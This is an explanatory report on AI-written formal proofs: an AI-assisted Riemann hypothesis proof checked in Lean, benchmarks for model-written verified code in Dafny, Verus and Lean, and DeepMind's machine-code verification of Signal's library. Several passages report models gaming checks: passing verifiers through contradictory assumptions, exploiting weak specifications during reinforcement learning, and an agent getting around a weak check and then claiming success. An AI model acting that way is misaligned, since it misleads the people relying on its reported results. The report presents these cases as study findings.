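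The library also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and so on. The result does not extend to the wider families of L-functions for which number theorists expect a similar statement to hold. Sutherland's checks cover the result for every Dirichlet L-function, but the joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis.

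### The Clay Institute's position

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times reported in December that no journal had yet published a complete account that people could read. If the institute's rules stay the same, it cannot consider an award before the end of 2028.

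Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the announcement historic but has not committed the institute to a prize. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, he told the BBC, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." The institute was still discussing how to treat a proof that relied so heavily on a model.

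Number theorists have raised few doubts about the proof's correctness. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP on the first day that it was probably the biggest event in the history of mathematics, though he had seen only Alpöge's note. Keating found the result several orders of magnitude more shocking than the October proof of the weaker hypothesis. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet.

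### Certainty without understanding

Alpöge's proof was certified within a day, but its strategy is only now becoming clear. With the Kepler conjecture, mathematicians understood the strategy of the proof long before they could be sure of every detail. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced that proof in 1998. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% certain that it was right. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014.

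Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written without AI, was announced on the same day. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when the Lean community finished with 17 million lines.

A certified proof has immediate uses even if nobody can explain it. Many theorems in number theory, and some in computing, assume the Riemann Hypothesis or its generalised version. In Lean, such a theorem takes the hypothesis as an assumption, and supplying Alpöge's proof makes the theorem unconditional if it assumes only the cases he proved. Theorems that need the hypothesis for wider families of L-functions remain conditional.

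Almost all number theorists already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, and they wanted more from a proof than the freedom to stop stating it as an assumption. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Keating's first impression was that this proof does something completely different from OpenAI's October argument. Nobody can tell how useful the proof's new ideas will be elsewhere until people have separated them from its routine calculations.

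Some mathematicians doubt that such a result counts as mathematics. Eugenia Cheng compares it to reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter, an achievement in helicopter technology rather than mountaineering. The Association for Human Mathematics has protested against presenting this kind of work as progress in the discipline. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, was "super excited" by the news but called the proof's origin in an AI system "slightly unsatisfying".

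In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably satisfy him, but he still has to work to understand it. Alpöge's openness about what he did not understand reassured Nestor Guillen of New York University, who thought the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool". Guillen doesn't expect people to stop solving problems, any more than they will stop dancing or writing poetry.

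Cheng's helicopter comparison applies to the activity of proving but not to the resulting proof. A climber cannot learn the route from a helicopter flight, but mathematicians can study what each lemma in a formal proof contributes and test a simpler version against the same checkers. Rubinstein has already published draft guides to the argument, and on 25 November researchers at Anthropic released a formal proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length and shorter than CompCert's 100,000 lines of Coq.

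The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, asks mathematicians to consider whether protecting the values of their field might be worth a delay in results. In a reply titled *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman asks what should happen if the shortest proof of a central conjecture is too long for anyone to comprehend, and imagines a 10-billion-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. That fear now looks exaggerated for the theorem whose proof was rapidly shortened to 76,000 lines. A proof of that length is still very hard to read, but specialists can divide it among themselves. Proofs of other theorems may not shrink in the same way.

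### General models and specialised provers

The largest results of late 2026 came from general language models. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI's Ramsey and prime-gap results came from ChatGPT 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Provers built specifically for Lean have done best in competitions and on smaller open problems: Aristotle and Seed Prover at the Olympiad, AxiomProver on the Putnam and Fel's conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus on the Erdős problems. Open systems are further behind. Mistral's Leanstral, released in March 2026, was the first open-source coding agent designed for Lean 4, but the Lean FRO's history lists no new theorem proved with it.

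General models probably have an advantage on research problems because they can develop an argument in ordinary language, draw on many fields, and formalize the proof later, whereas AlphaProof searched for tactics in Lean from the start. No controlled experiment has tested this explanation. The companies chose their own problems, used unreleased models, and had very different amounts of computing power. ENTER.CO cites a reported cost of $15 million for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, with 10,000 AI systems running in parallel.

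People also contributed more to some results than to others. Alpöge steered Claude for six weeks, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* cautions that his note gives no procedure an ordinary subscriber could follow to get the same result. Forecasters had not expected the result so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

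## How do models verify software, and how often do they succeed?

When a prover works on a theorem, the statement is fixed and only the proof is missing. Software verification also involves a program and a specification, and either may be wrong or not yet written. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALGOVERI* that proofs about programs must deal with changing state, mutable memory and termination, which don't arise in abstract algebra. Models also have less to learn from. Tan estimates that there is orders of magnitude less verified code than formal mathematics. In Dafny and Verus, an SMT solver does much of the reasoning, and the model mainly writes the annotations the solver needs, especially loop invariants.

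### A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n

Tan gives this example in Dafny:

```
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The solver can't run the loop for every possible n, so it relies on the two invariants, which must hold each time the program reaches the loop's test. They state that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and that s = i(i+1)/2, the sum of the first i numbers. Dafny generates three proof obligations:

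1. The invariants are true at the start. Before the first pass, i = 0 and s = 0. Since n is a natural number, 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, and 0 = 0 × 1 / 2.
2. The body of the loop preserves them. Assume that both invariants hold and that i < n, so the loop runs again. The new value of i is i + 1, which is at most n. The new sum is i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is the second invariant with i + 1 in place of i.
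3. They are sufficient at the end. The loop stops when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n still holds, i must equal n, so s = n(n+1)/2, as the specification requires.

This is a proof by induction on the number of passes. Dafny must also show that the loop ends, which it can do here without help because n − i is never negative and shrinks with every pass.

### Repairing a wrong invariant

Suppose a model writes s = i(i−1)/2 as the second invariant. This is true at the start, when both sides are 0, but after one pass i = 1 and s = 1, while the formula gives 0. Dafny reports the line and says it could not prove that the loop maintains the invariant. The model receives this message along with its code. It can then work through one pass and find that the body adds i + 1 to the sum, while the formula grows by only i. Changing i − 1 to i + 1 corrects the mistake.

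Leaving out i ≤ n produces a different error. The loop maintains the remaining invariant, but Dafny cannot prove the `ensures` line because the loop's exit condition guarantees only that i ≥ n, not that i = n. If n = 3, the values i = 5 and s = 15 would satisfy the remaining invariant and end the loop, although the sum should be 6. The program never reaches i = 5, but the solver cannot rule it out without the missing invariant. A failed verification therefore doesn't always mean that the program has a bug. The error message shows which obligation failed, and the model has to find a fact that proves it.

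### Four tasks

Benchmarks test four different tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Proving given code | Code and specification | A proof, in a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle |
| Filling in annotations | Code and specification | Loop invariants and assertions for Dafny or Verus |
| Vericoding | Specification | Code, with a proof that it meets the specification |
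| Writing the specification | A description in ordinary language | A formal specification |

For example, deleting the two `invariant` lines from `SumN` leaves an annotation task, and deleting everything between the outer braces leaves a vericoding task. If a model receives only the request "add the numbers from 1 to n", it must write the specification too.

Success on one task is a poor predictor of success on the others. VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, tested the same model on several tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark's results for GPT-5.5, which had one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 92.18% of the problems and a correct specification for 48.31%. Given both the specification and the code, it wrote a proof that Verus accepted for 13.95% of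 the problems. Given only the description, it produced all three for 5.29%. The benchmark judged the code and most specifications by running tests, which can miss a specification that is too weak.

### Proofs and annotations for existing code

Baldur, which Emily First and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early attempt to have language models write whole proofs at once for software verification. It used a model fine-tuned on Isabelle proofs. If Isabelle rejected a proof, a second fine-tuned model used the failed proof and the error message to attempt a repair. Adding Baldur to Thor, the best earlier system, raised the share of 6,336 Isabelle theorems proved by 8.7 percentage points, to 65.7%. The theorems came from general Isabelle libraries, which include a lot of mathematics, so these figures are only indirect evidence about software.

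DafnyBench tests annotation with 782 Dafny programs from which the developers removed the hints. A model has to restore enough of them for verification to succeed. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score rose from 68% with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. For 96% of the programs, at least one of the nine models tested succeeded.

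Much of these scores comes from letting models retry after errors. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that revises its annotations after each error. GPT-5.5 solved 54.6% of DafnyBench in one attempt and 88.9% as part of this agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent solved 92.7%. GPT-5.5's single-attempt score is lower than Claude 3 Opus's score from two years earlier, but Claude 3 Opus could retry after errors. Scores with different numbers of retries therefore don't reliably show which model is better.

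### Writing the code and the proof together

Bursuc and colleagues coined the term "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes unverified code from a description. Their September 2025 benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. After quality checks, they tested nine general models on 2,100 to 2,400 tasks in each language. They reported another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because the specifications were weaker. Models usually had five attempts at a task, were given the verifier's errors after each failure, and could change their code to make the proof easier.

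| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The paper's headline figures, in the middle column, show what nine models can do together in about 45 attempts. The last column is therefore a better guide to what a user of one model could have expected.

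Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between languages. Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have seen less of it. Verus also uses unbounded integers in specifications but Rust's fixed-size integers in the program, so the model must prove that no calculation overflows. If `SumN` used unsigned 32-bit integers, the sum would overflow once n reached 92,682. The specification would then need a limit on n, and the proof would have to show that every intermediate sum stays in range. For Lean, they think the main cause is that models have trained mostly on mathematical proofs. A person writing Lean also sees the remaining goals continuously, while the models received feedback only five times.

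The languages also had different tasks, and language models had translated many of the specifications from one language to another. In a manual check of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The tasks could typically be solved in under 100 lines of code.

Zhao and colleagues designed AlgoVeri, released in February 2026, to remove the mismatch between tasks. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms and data structures. Many of these depend on a global property. For example, each rotation in a red–black tree is fairly easy to verify, but a proof of insertion must show that the whole tree stays balanced. The table gives the share of problems where the proof passed and a language-model judge agreed that the code used the requested algorithm.

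| Model | Rounds of repair | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny still led when the problems were the same across languages, so differences between tasks cannot explain the whole gap in the earlier benchmark. The ranking of Verus and Lean is less certain because GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine problems in each. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the specifications equivalent made some of them unnatural for Lean.

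The judge made a large difference in Dafny, where Gemini-3 Flash scored 55.8% before the judge checked its solutions. Some rejected solutions used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, and others passed the verifier by using a contradictory assumption.

Gemini-3 Flash made different mistakes in each language. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax within a few rounds of repair and then worked on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds, probably because Verus code must follow both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. Repair nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, stopped improving after about three rounds and did at least as well when it used the same amount of compute on fresh attempts.

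Training can also raise the pass rate, but its results depend heavily on the specifications. Tan's first reinforcement learning run on Dafny raised the rate from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model learned to exploit weak specifications. After he removed the vulnerable tasks, the rate reached 31.1%.

### Scores in October 2026

About eight months after AlgoVeri's original Lean scores were reported, EasyProver, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), resolved all 77 AlgoVeri problems. It also resolved all 189 problems in VERINA, a Lean benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 had an end-to-end proof success rate of 4.9%, according to Tan. On NTP4VC, it resolved 597 of 600 tasks, proving 588 and disproving nine. It uses an off-the-shelf language model with no extra training. The paper acknowledges that contaminated training data would affect how these scores should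 be interpreted, but not whether the proofs are correct. EasyProver left almost half of a further set of statements unresolved.

Results on VeriContest's proof task changed just as quickly. Serbanuta and colleagues tested Rust-Prover, a verifier developed by their employer, Asymptotic. It translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean and turns the specification into one or more theorems, which an agent then tries to prove. The agent can test drafts freely but gets at most 40 official checks per proof. Claude Opus 5.5, as the agent, proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems in about 35 hours. It proved 71% of them at the first official check, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

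One of these problems is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer. The program keeps the remaining digits in one variable and the partial result in another. Opus 5.5 found the invariant that neither variable is negative and that continuing from their current values always gives the expected answer. It completed the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in two minutes. The benchmark's own Verus proof, which the agent had not seen, uses almost the same invariant.

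GPT-5.5 scored 13.95% with one attempt in Verus, while Opus 5.5 scored 100% in Lean with repeated feedback, so the two results are not directly comparable. Newer models were still an important part of the improvement. With Rust-Prover's tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved nothing in 43 attempts at ten sample theorems, while Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50. Switching to Lean was probably less important, since Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when the team ran it under the benchmark's own Verus rules.

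The Lean theorems are about the translated program, so applying them to the original Rust program requires trusting the translation. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the Rust and Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no difference in their outputs.

### From functions to repositories

Even perfect scores on such benchmarks do not show how well models handle whole software projects. According to Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard*, tasks average about 30 lines of code in Verus-Bench, a collection of algorithm problems, and about 950 in VeruSAGE-Bench, which draws on operating systems, storage systems and other verified projects. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a project's modules depend on one another and that its developers often define their own language constructs. A model cannot have learned these constructs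 from other code, so it has to find the relevant definitions before starting the proof.

Tan reported only weak preliminary results on Dalek-Bench, a set of Lean tasks based on a cryptography library that Signal uses. Newer agents have done far better on individual proofs from real projects. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) contains 500 Lean proof obligations, along with the project files each depends on. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested agents on only 100 of them. Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 without special proof tools, compared with 65 for an earlier baseline using Gemini 3 Pro. The agent software had a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks in Codex but 67 in another program, OpenCode, at the same effort setting. Under a stricter rule that allows only Lean's three standard axioms, the scores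 for Claude Code and Codex fell to between 82 and 89, because some of the projects' own lemmas depend on unfinished proofs or other axioms.

In these tests, the model fills one gap in a project that people have already verified, and it can often use their lemmas. *SeVerus* (2026) measures how much this helps by taking 819 tasks from six Verus projects and removing more and more of the surrounding proof, creating 10,095 levels of difficulty.

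*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on whole projects. It converted 43 repositories from Python, Dafny, Verus or Coq into Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, an agent had 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification. In a version that looked easier, the agent received working code and wrote only the proofs. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved all of its specifications.

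| Agent's model | Solved, code and proof | Solved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in the main test but completed only 63% of the repositories. A repository has 63 specifications on average. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would have about a 0.02% chance (0.873^63) of completing a repository of that size. It completed far more because its failures were concentrated in a few repositories. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten unproved specifications.

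Ye and colleagues found that the specifications that remained unproved in a repository typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had not discovered. Retrying each specification separately would not help much in such cases. Invariants also took up most of the effort in seL4's largest proof.

In the main test, the successful agents built their own libraries of helper lemmas, which made up a median of 74% of the proof lines in solved repositories. Ye and colleagues also used one agent's solutions to measure how long a chain of helper lemmas each specification needed. In the other runs, agents proved 84% of the specifications that needed no helper lemma and 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

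Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by writing the code themselves. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications, while the same agents proved only 201 for the original code. But agents seldom returned to the code when they got stuck on a proof. GPT-5.5 at very high effort had written a median of 65 lines of code after 30 minutes and added almost none after that, while its proofs grew to more than 1,000 lines.

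Vero probably understates what the best agents could do by late 2026, since the models it tested predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out. But it is also easier than real systems work in some ways. Thirty of its repositories come from Python and average about 800 lines of source code, and it leaves out most concurrent software. It also doesn't test maintenance, which took seL4's developers a lot of work.

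## What has machine-written proof achieved on deployed code?

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Code in daily use is harder to verify than most benchmark tasks because its developers wrote it to run fast rather than to be easy to verify. It also usually has no formal specification, so somebody has to define "secure" before a prover can start. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which writes its proofs in Lean.

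### The guarantees of the Signal protocol

Two people who have never been in contact first need a shared secret. Signal's handshake, PQXDH, lets the sender compute one while the recipient is offline, using keys that the recipient has left on a server. After that, every message gets its own key. In simplified form, both phones hold a chain key kᵢ and compute

(kᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = F(kᵢ),

where mᵢ encrypts message i and F is a function that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. Both phones then delete kᵢ. An attacker who steals k₅ cannot work back to k₄, so earlier messages stay secret. This property is forward secrecy.

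The same attacker can still compute k₆, k₇ and every later key. The phones therefore keep exchanging fresh key material and mix each new shared secret s into the chain, k′ = G(k, s). An attacker who knows k but not s can no longer read new messages. This protection, called post-compromise security, works only if the attacker has lost access to the phone by then.

A large quantum computer could break the exchange that originally produced s. Signal's current design, the Triple Ratchet, runs a second, quantum-resistant chain beside the first and combines their keys, so an attacker has to break both. DeepMind's agents proved forward secrecy, post-compromise security and authentication (that messages come from the holder of the expected key). They also proved that the secret from the handshake stays secret.

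### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect. It treats messages as expressions that an attacker can manipulate only by fixed rules, such as dec(enc(m, k), k) = m. An attacker who has enc(m, k) but not k learns nothing about m, because no rule applies.

A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and allows the attacker any efficient algorithm. A typical theorem has the form

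P(attack succeeds) ≤ N × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εᵣ),

where N is the number of sessions and each ε is the chance of breaking one cryptographic building block. With about a million sessions (2^20) and three building blocks that an attacker can each break with probability at most 2^−80, the bound is 3 × 2^−60, or about 2.6 × 10^−18.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents' computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The only proof that covers an attacker with a future quantum computer is a symbolic proof of the handshake's secrecy. The quantum guarantee is therefore narrower and relies on the more idealised model.

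### From the protocol to machine instructions

An implementation can have bugs even when the protocol is flawless. DeepMind's agents worked on libsignal compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of the Arm processors used in most phones. They first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program. Each instruction is defined as a function from one machine state to the next. For example, `ADD X0, X1, X2` sets register X0 to (X1 + X2) mod 2^64, leaves the other registers unchanged and moves on to the next instruction.

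The agents then had to prove that long sequences of such steps do what the specification requires. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for linking the specification to the binary, so more than four fifths of the proof concerns the machine code.

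Proving the binary correct means that the Rust compiler doesn't have to be trusted. If the compiler introduced a bug that broke a proved property, the proof would fail. The Lean definitions of the processor have to be trusted instead, since an error in them could make a proof hold for the defined processor but not the real one.

### Four weeks of people and agents

The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for several kinds of agent. One kind drafted specifications under human guidance, and human experts reviewed every specification. Prover agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, then worked on the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

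That last rule matters because agents sometimes cheat. *The Prover Is the Judge*, a July 2026 paper on security software that AI agents wrote and verified in the language Ada/SPARK, reports that an agent got around a weak check and then claimed success.

DeepMind says the verification took four weeks. Its product was about 6.5 million lines of Lean, resting on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions that have to be right. (The summary attached to the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines", but the announcement's text gives more than six million.)

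Nobody can read all 6.5 million lines of the development. A commenter on Schneier's (2026) post, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, estimates that a paperback holds 10,000 lines and asks who is going to read it all. By that estimate, the development would fill 650 paperbacks, but people must read and judge fewer than three paperbacks' worth, because the kernel checks the rest. The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for a person to look at again, or about 65,000 lines if the percentage refers to the whole development.

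Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs, the reverse of the seL4 project. They conclude that once proofs take little effort, the hard question is "what to prove". They also found that writing specifications against real code was a "stress test" for the published descriptions of the cryptography.

### Two old bugs

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they examined. That could mean the code is good, or that the specifications are too weak to expose its faults. To check the specifications, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the binary. In both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

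This is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, because a prover can also fail on correct code. It shows that the specifications rule out these two bugs. But the researchers chose bugs they already knew about, and two cases are too few to estimate how many other bugs the specifications would miss.

### What the proof leaves out

The researchers verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal, and only the parts that set up a conversation between two people and exchange their messages. Tom's Hardware overstates the scope when it calls the result a "complete formal proof" of Signal's encryption code.

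| Part of the system | Status in the proof |
|---|---|
| Handshake and messages between two people | Proved for the compiled code |
| Low-level cryptographic routines | Assumed to meet written contracts |
| Key generation | Excluded |
| Arm instructions and Linux system calls | Trusted definitions |
| The rest of the app and the phone | Not covered |

A contract states what a routine receives and what it must return. The proof relies on the contract, so it would not detect a mistake inside the routine, a limit that Libnanews' *Signal* describes.

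Key generation has failed badly in other software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites the case of Debian, a version of Linux, which in 2008 had to repair an OpenSSL package whose random numbers were predictable. A correct handshake doesn't help if an attacker can guess the keys. The proof also wouldn't catch a tampered app that copied messages before encrypting them.

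Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work gave the company greater confidence in its code. Chaudhuri, however, told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method covers all the world's software, as The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports.

### Was it the first?

Kohli and Chaudhuri, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol "like this" before, with or without AI. The technical paper claims, more exactly, that the proofs are the first to connect protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

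Signal's protocol already had machine-checked proofs. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues verified the handshake in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (2023), using ProVerif for symbolic proofs and CryptoVerif for computational ones. They found some issues and worked with Signal's developers on improvements. But they analysed a model of the design, so a programming error in libsignal could not have affected their result. *From Specs to Apps* (2026), published two months before DeepMind's announcement, also concerns models, in this case of Signal and WhatsApp.

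The verification company Cryspen, where Bhargavan works, has also verified some of the code. Its proofs cover the core of the new quantum-resistant ratchet and catch changes that would break an invariant and might crash the program. They concern the code's internal consistency, unlike DeepMind's theorems, which concern what an attacker can learn. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* acknowledges that verifying the whole Signal codebase is still some way off.

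Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal in Lean, was also under way months earlier. Slides by Max Tegmark of the Beneficial AI Foundation, which hosts the project, list protocol specification and verification as part of the project's work. Lean's slides for the launch present new automation for the thousands of small proof obligations that such code generates, and describe verification at Signal's scale as "slow and painful" without it. The idea appeared first in Signal Shot, but that project is still in progress, so it doesn't contradict a claim to the first finished proof.

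These comparisons therefore don't contradict the paper's claim. Whether the announcement's broader claim is true depends on what "like this" means. In 2013, researchers including Bhargavan published miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They wrote miTLS as a reference implementation, whereas DeepMind verified a library already in wide use.

*Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that DeepMind's researchers acknowledged this earlier verification work by Signal also made their analysis faster.

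Code around a formally verified component can still have vulnerabilities. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, gives its side of a public dispute with a company named CE Labs and alleges six vulnerabilities in CE Labs' code. According to the firm, the two most severe are in hpke-rs, a library that Signal's code depends on, and there are further bugs in verified code.

### Rust code translated into Lean

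Microsoft is verifying Rust code in SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. This is the kind of low-level code that DeepMind assumed was correct. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that code written for speed rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a published standard.

ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method of agreeing on a key, shows why. Its arithmetic uses remainders after division by 3329, but division is slow, and on some processors its timing can reveal secrets. Programmers often multiply and shift instead. To reduce x, they compute

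t = ⌊20159x / 2^26⌋ and then x − 3329t.

For x = 10,000 this gives t = 3 and a remainder of 13, which is correct. The shortcut works for every 16-bit number and for larger numbers up to 153,132. At 153,133 it gives −1 instead of 3,328. Random tests with small inputs would never reveal this error, but a proof can succeed only if x is limited to exclude the inputs that cause it.

The tool Aeneas translates Rust code into Lean so that a prover can reason about it. For example, a Rust function might add 1 to a number stored in memory. While the function has permission to change that number, Rust's rules stop any other part of the program from reading or changing it. Aeneas can therefore replace the change in memory with a mathematical function that takes the old value and returns either the new one or an overflow error, so the Lean proof doesn't have to deal with memory. But users must trust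 both the translation and the Rust compiler, which DeepMind's method avoids.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports results with these tools on ML-KEM, the SHA-3 hash function and other standard algorithms. Agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs, though it was not among the strongest models by the time the paper appeared.

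One of the verified standards, HPKE, lets users combine different algorithms for the same job, so a proof has to cover every permitted combination. The paper names this flexibility as its main difficulty. *The Prover Is the Judge* documents a case of incomplete coverage, in which a quantum-resistant encoder passed its proof although it worked for only one of its standard's parameter sets.

Companies are also starting to assemble such tools into services. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how their firm, Runtime Verification, verifies production cryptography. The firm translates the code with Aeneas or a similar tool, Hax, and uses existing Lean libraries for the mathematical definitions that the code must match. Two commercial provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, then try to prove the remaining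 goals. The paper is an experience report by the company's own staff, so it is not an independent test.

### When the code or the prover changes

A proof covers one version of a program, and libsignal changes often. *From Specs to Apps* cites version 0.88.1, dated 2026, and by August *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* was citing version 0.96.3.

Changes are especially likely to invalidate proofs about machine code. A new compiler can produce different instructions from the same source code, which could invalidate parts of the 5.3 million lines that deal with the binary. The specifications that people reviewed and the reasoning about the protocol would remain valid. Agents might repair the rest quickly, but DeepMind's reported four weeks were for the first proof, so they don't show how long an update would take. On seL4, one small change took about a person-year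 to re-verify.

Cryspen's proofs for Signal are some evidence that upkeep can become routine. They run automatically whenever a developer changes the code, and Signal's own engineers maintain and extend them. However, they are much more limited than DeepMind's proofs.

The choice of method also affects proof maintenance. The Lean FRO says Leonardo de Moura, who created the SMT solver Z3, started Lean partly because small edits to a program could make the solver fail on proofs it had previously found. A Lean proof can break too, but the person or agent repairing it can see which goal remains unproved.

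Machine-written proofs tend to be wordier than human ones, which makes them harder for people to repair. *Scaling Verification* used Lean's automation and detailed instructions to keep its proofs short. Only 14 of the roughly 5,100 proofs exceed 500 lines, and the longest has 1,100.

When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, users of the proof assistant had to build a tool, Mathport, to convert existing projects. Coding agents can now attempt much larger conversions. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents working in parallel ported the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Such a port needs a separate check that the definitions still mean the same thing, because Lean's kernel cannot compare them with the Rocq originals.

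### What the savings amount to

Tom's Hardware compares DeepMind's four weeks with twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert. The seL4 and CompCert figures are in person-years, while the four weeks are calendar time for a team whose paper has nine authors. The team also used an unknown amount of computing. DeepMind did the work for Signal for free and has not disclosed its cost, so nobody can calculate what a customer would pay.

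The *Scaling Verification* paper reports a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models. This can't be compared with seL4's $362 per line, which includes the cost of the code. The newer figure covers only verification and seems to be mainly the cost of using the models, since it varies with the model.

*CompCert4Lean*'s six weeks cannot be compared directly with CompCert's six person-years either, because the agents could follow the complete proof that Xavier Leroy's team had to invent.

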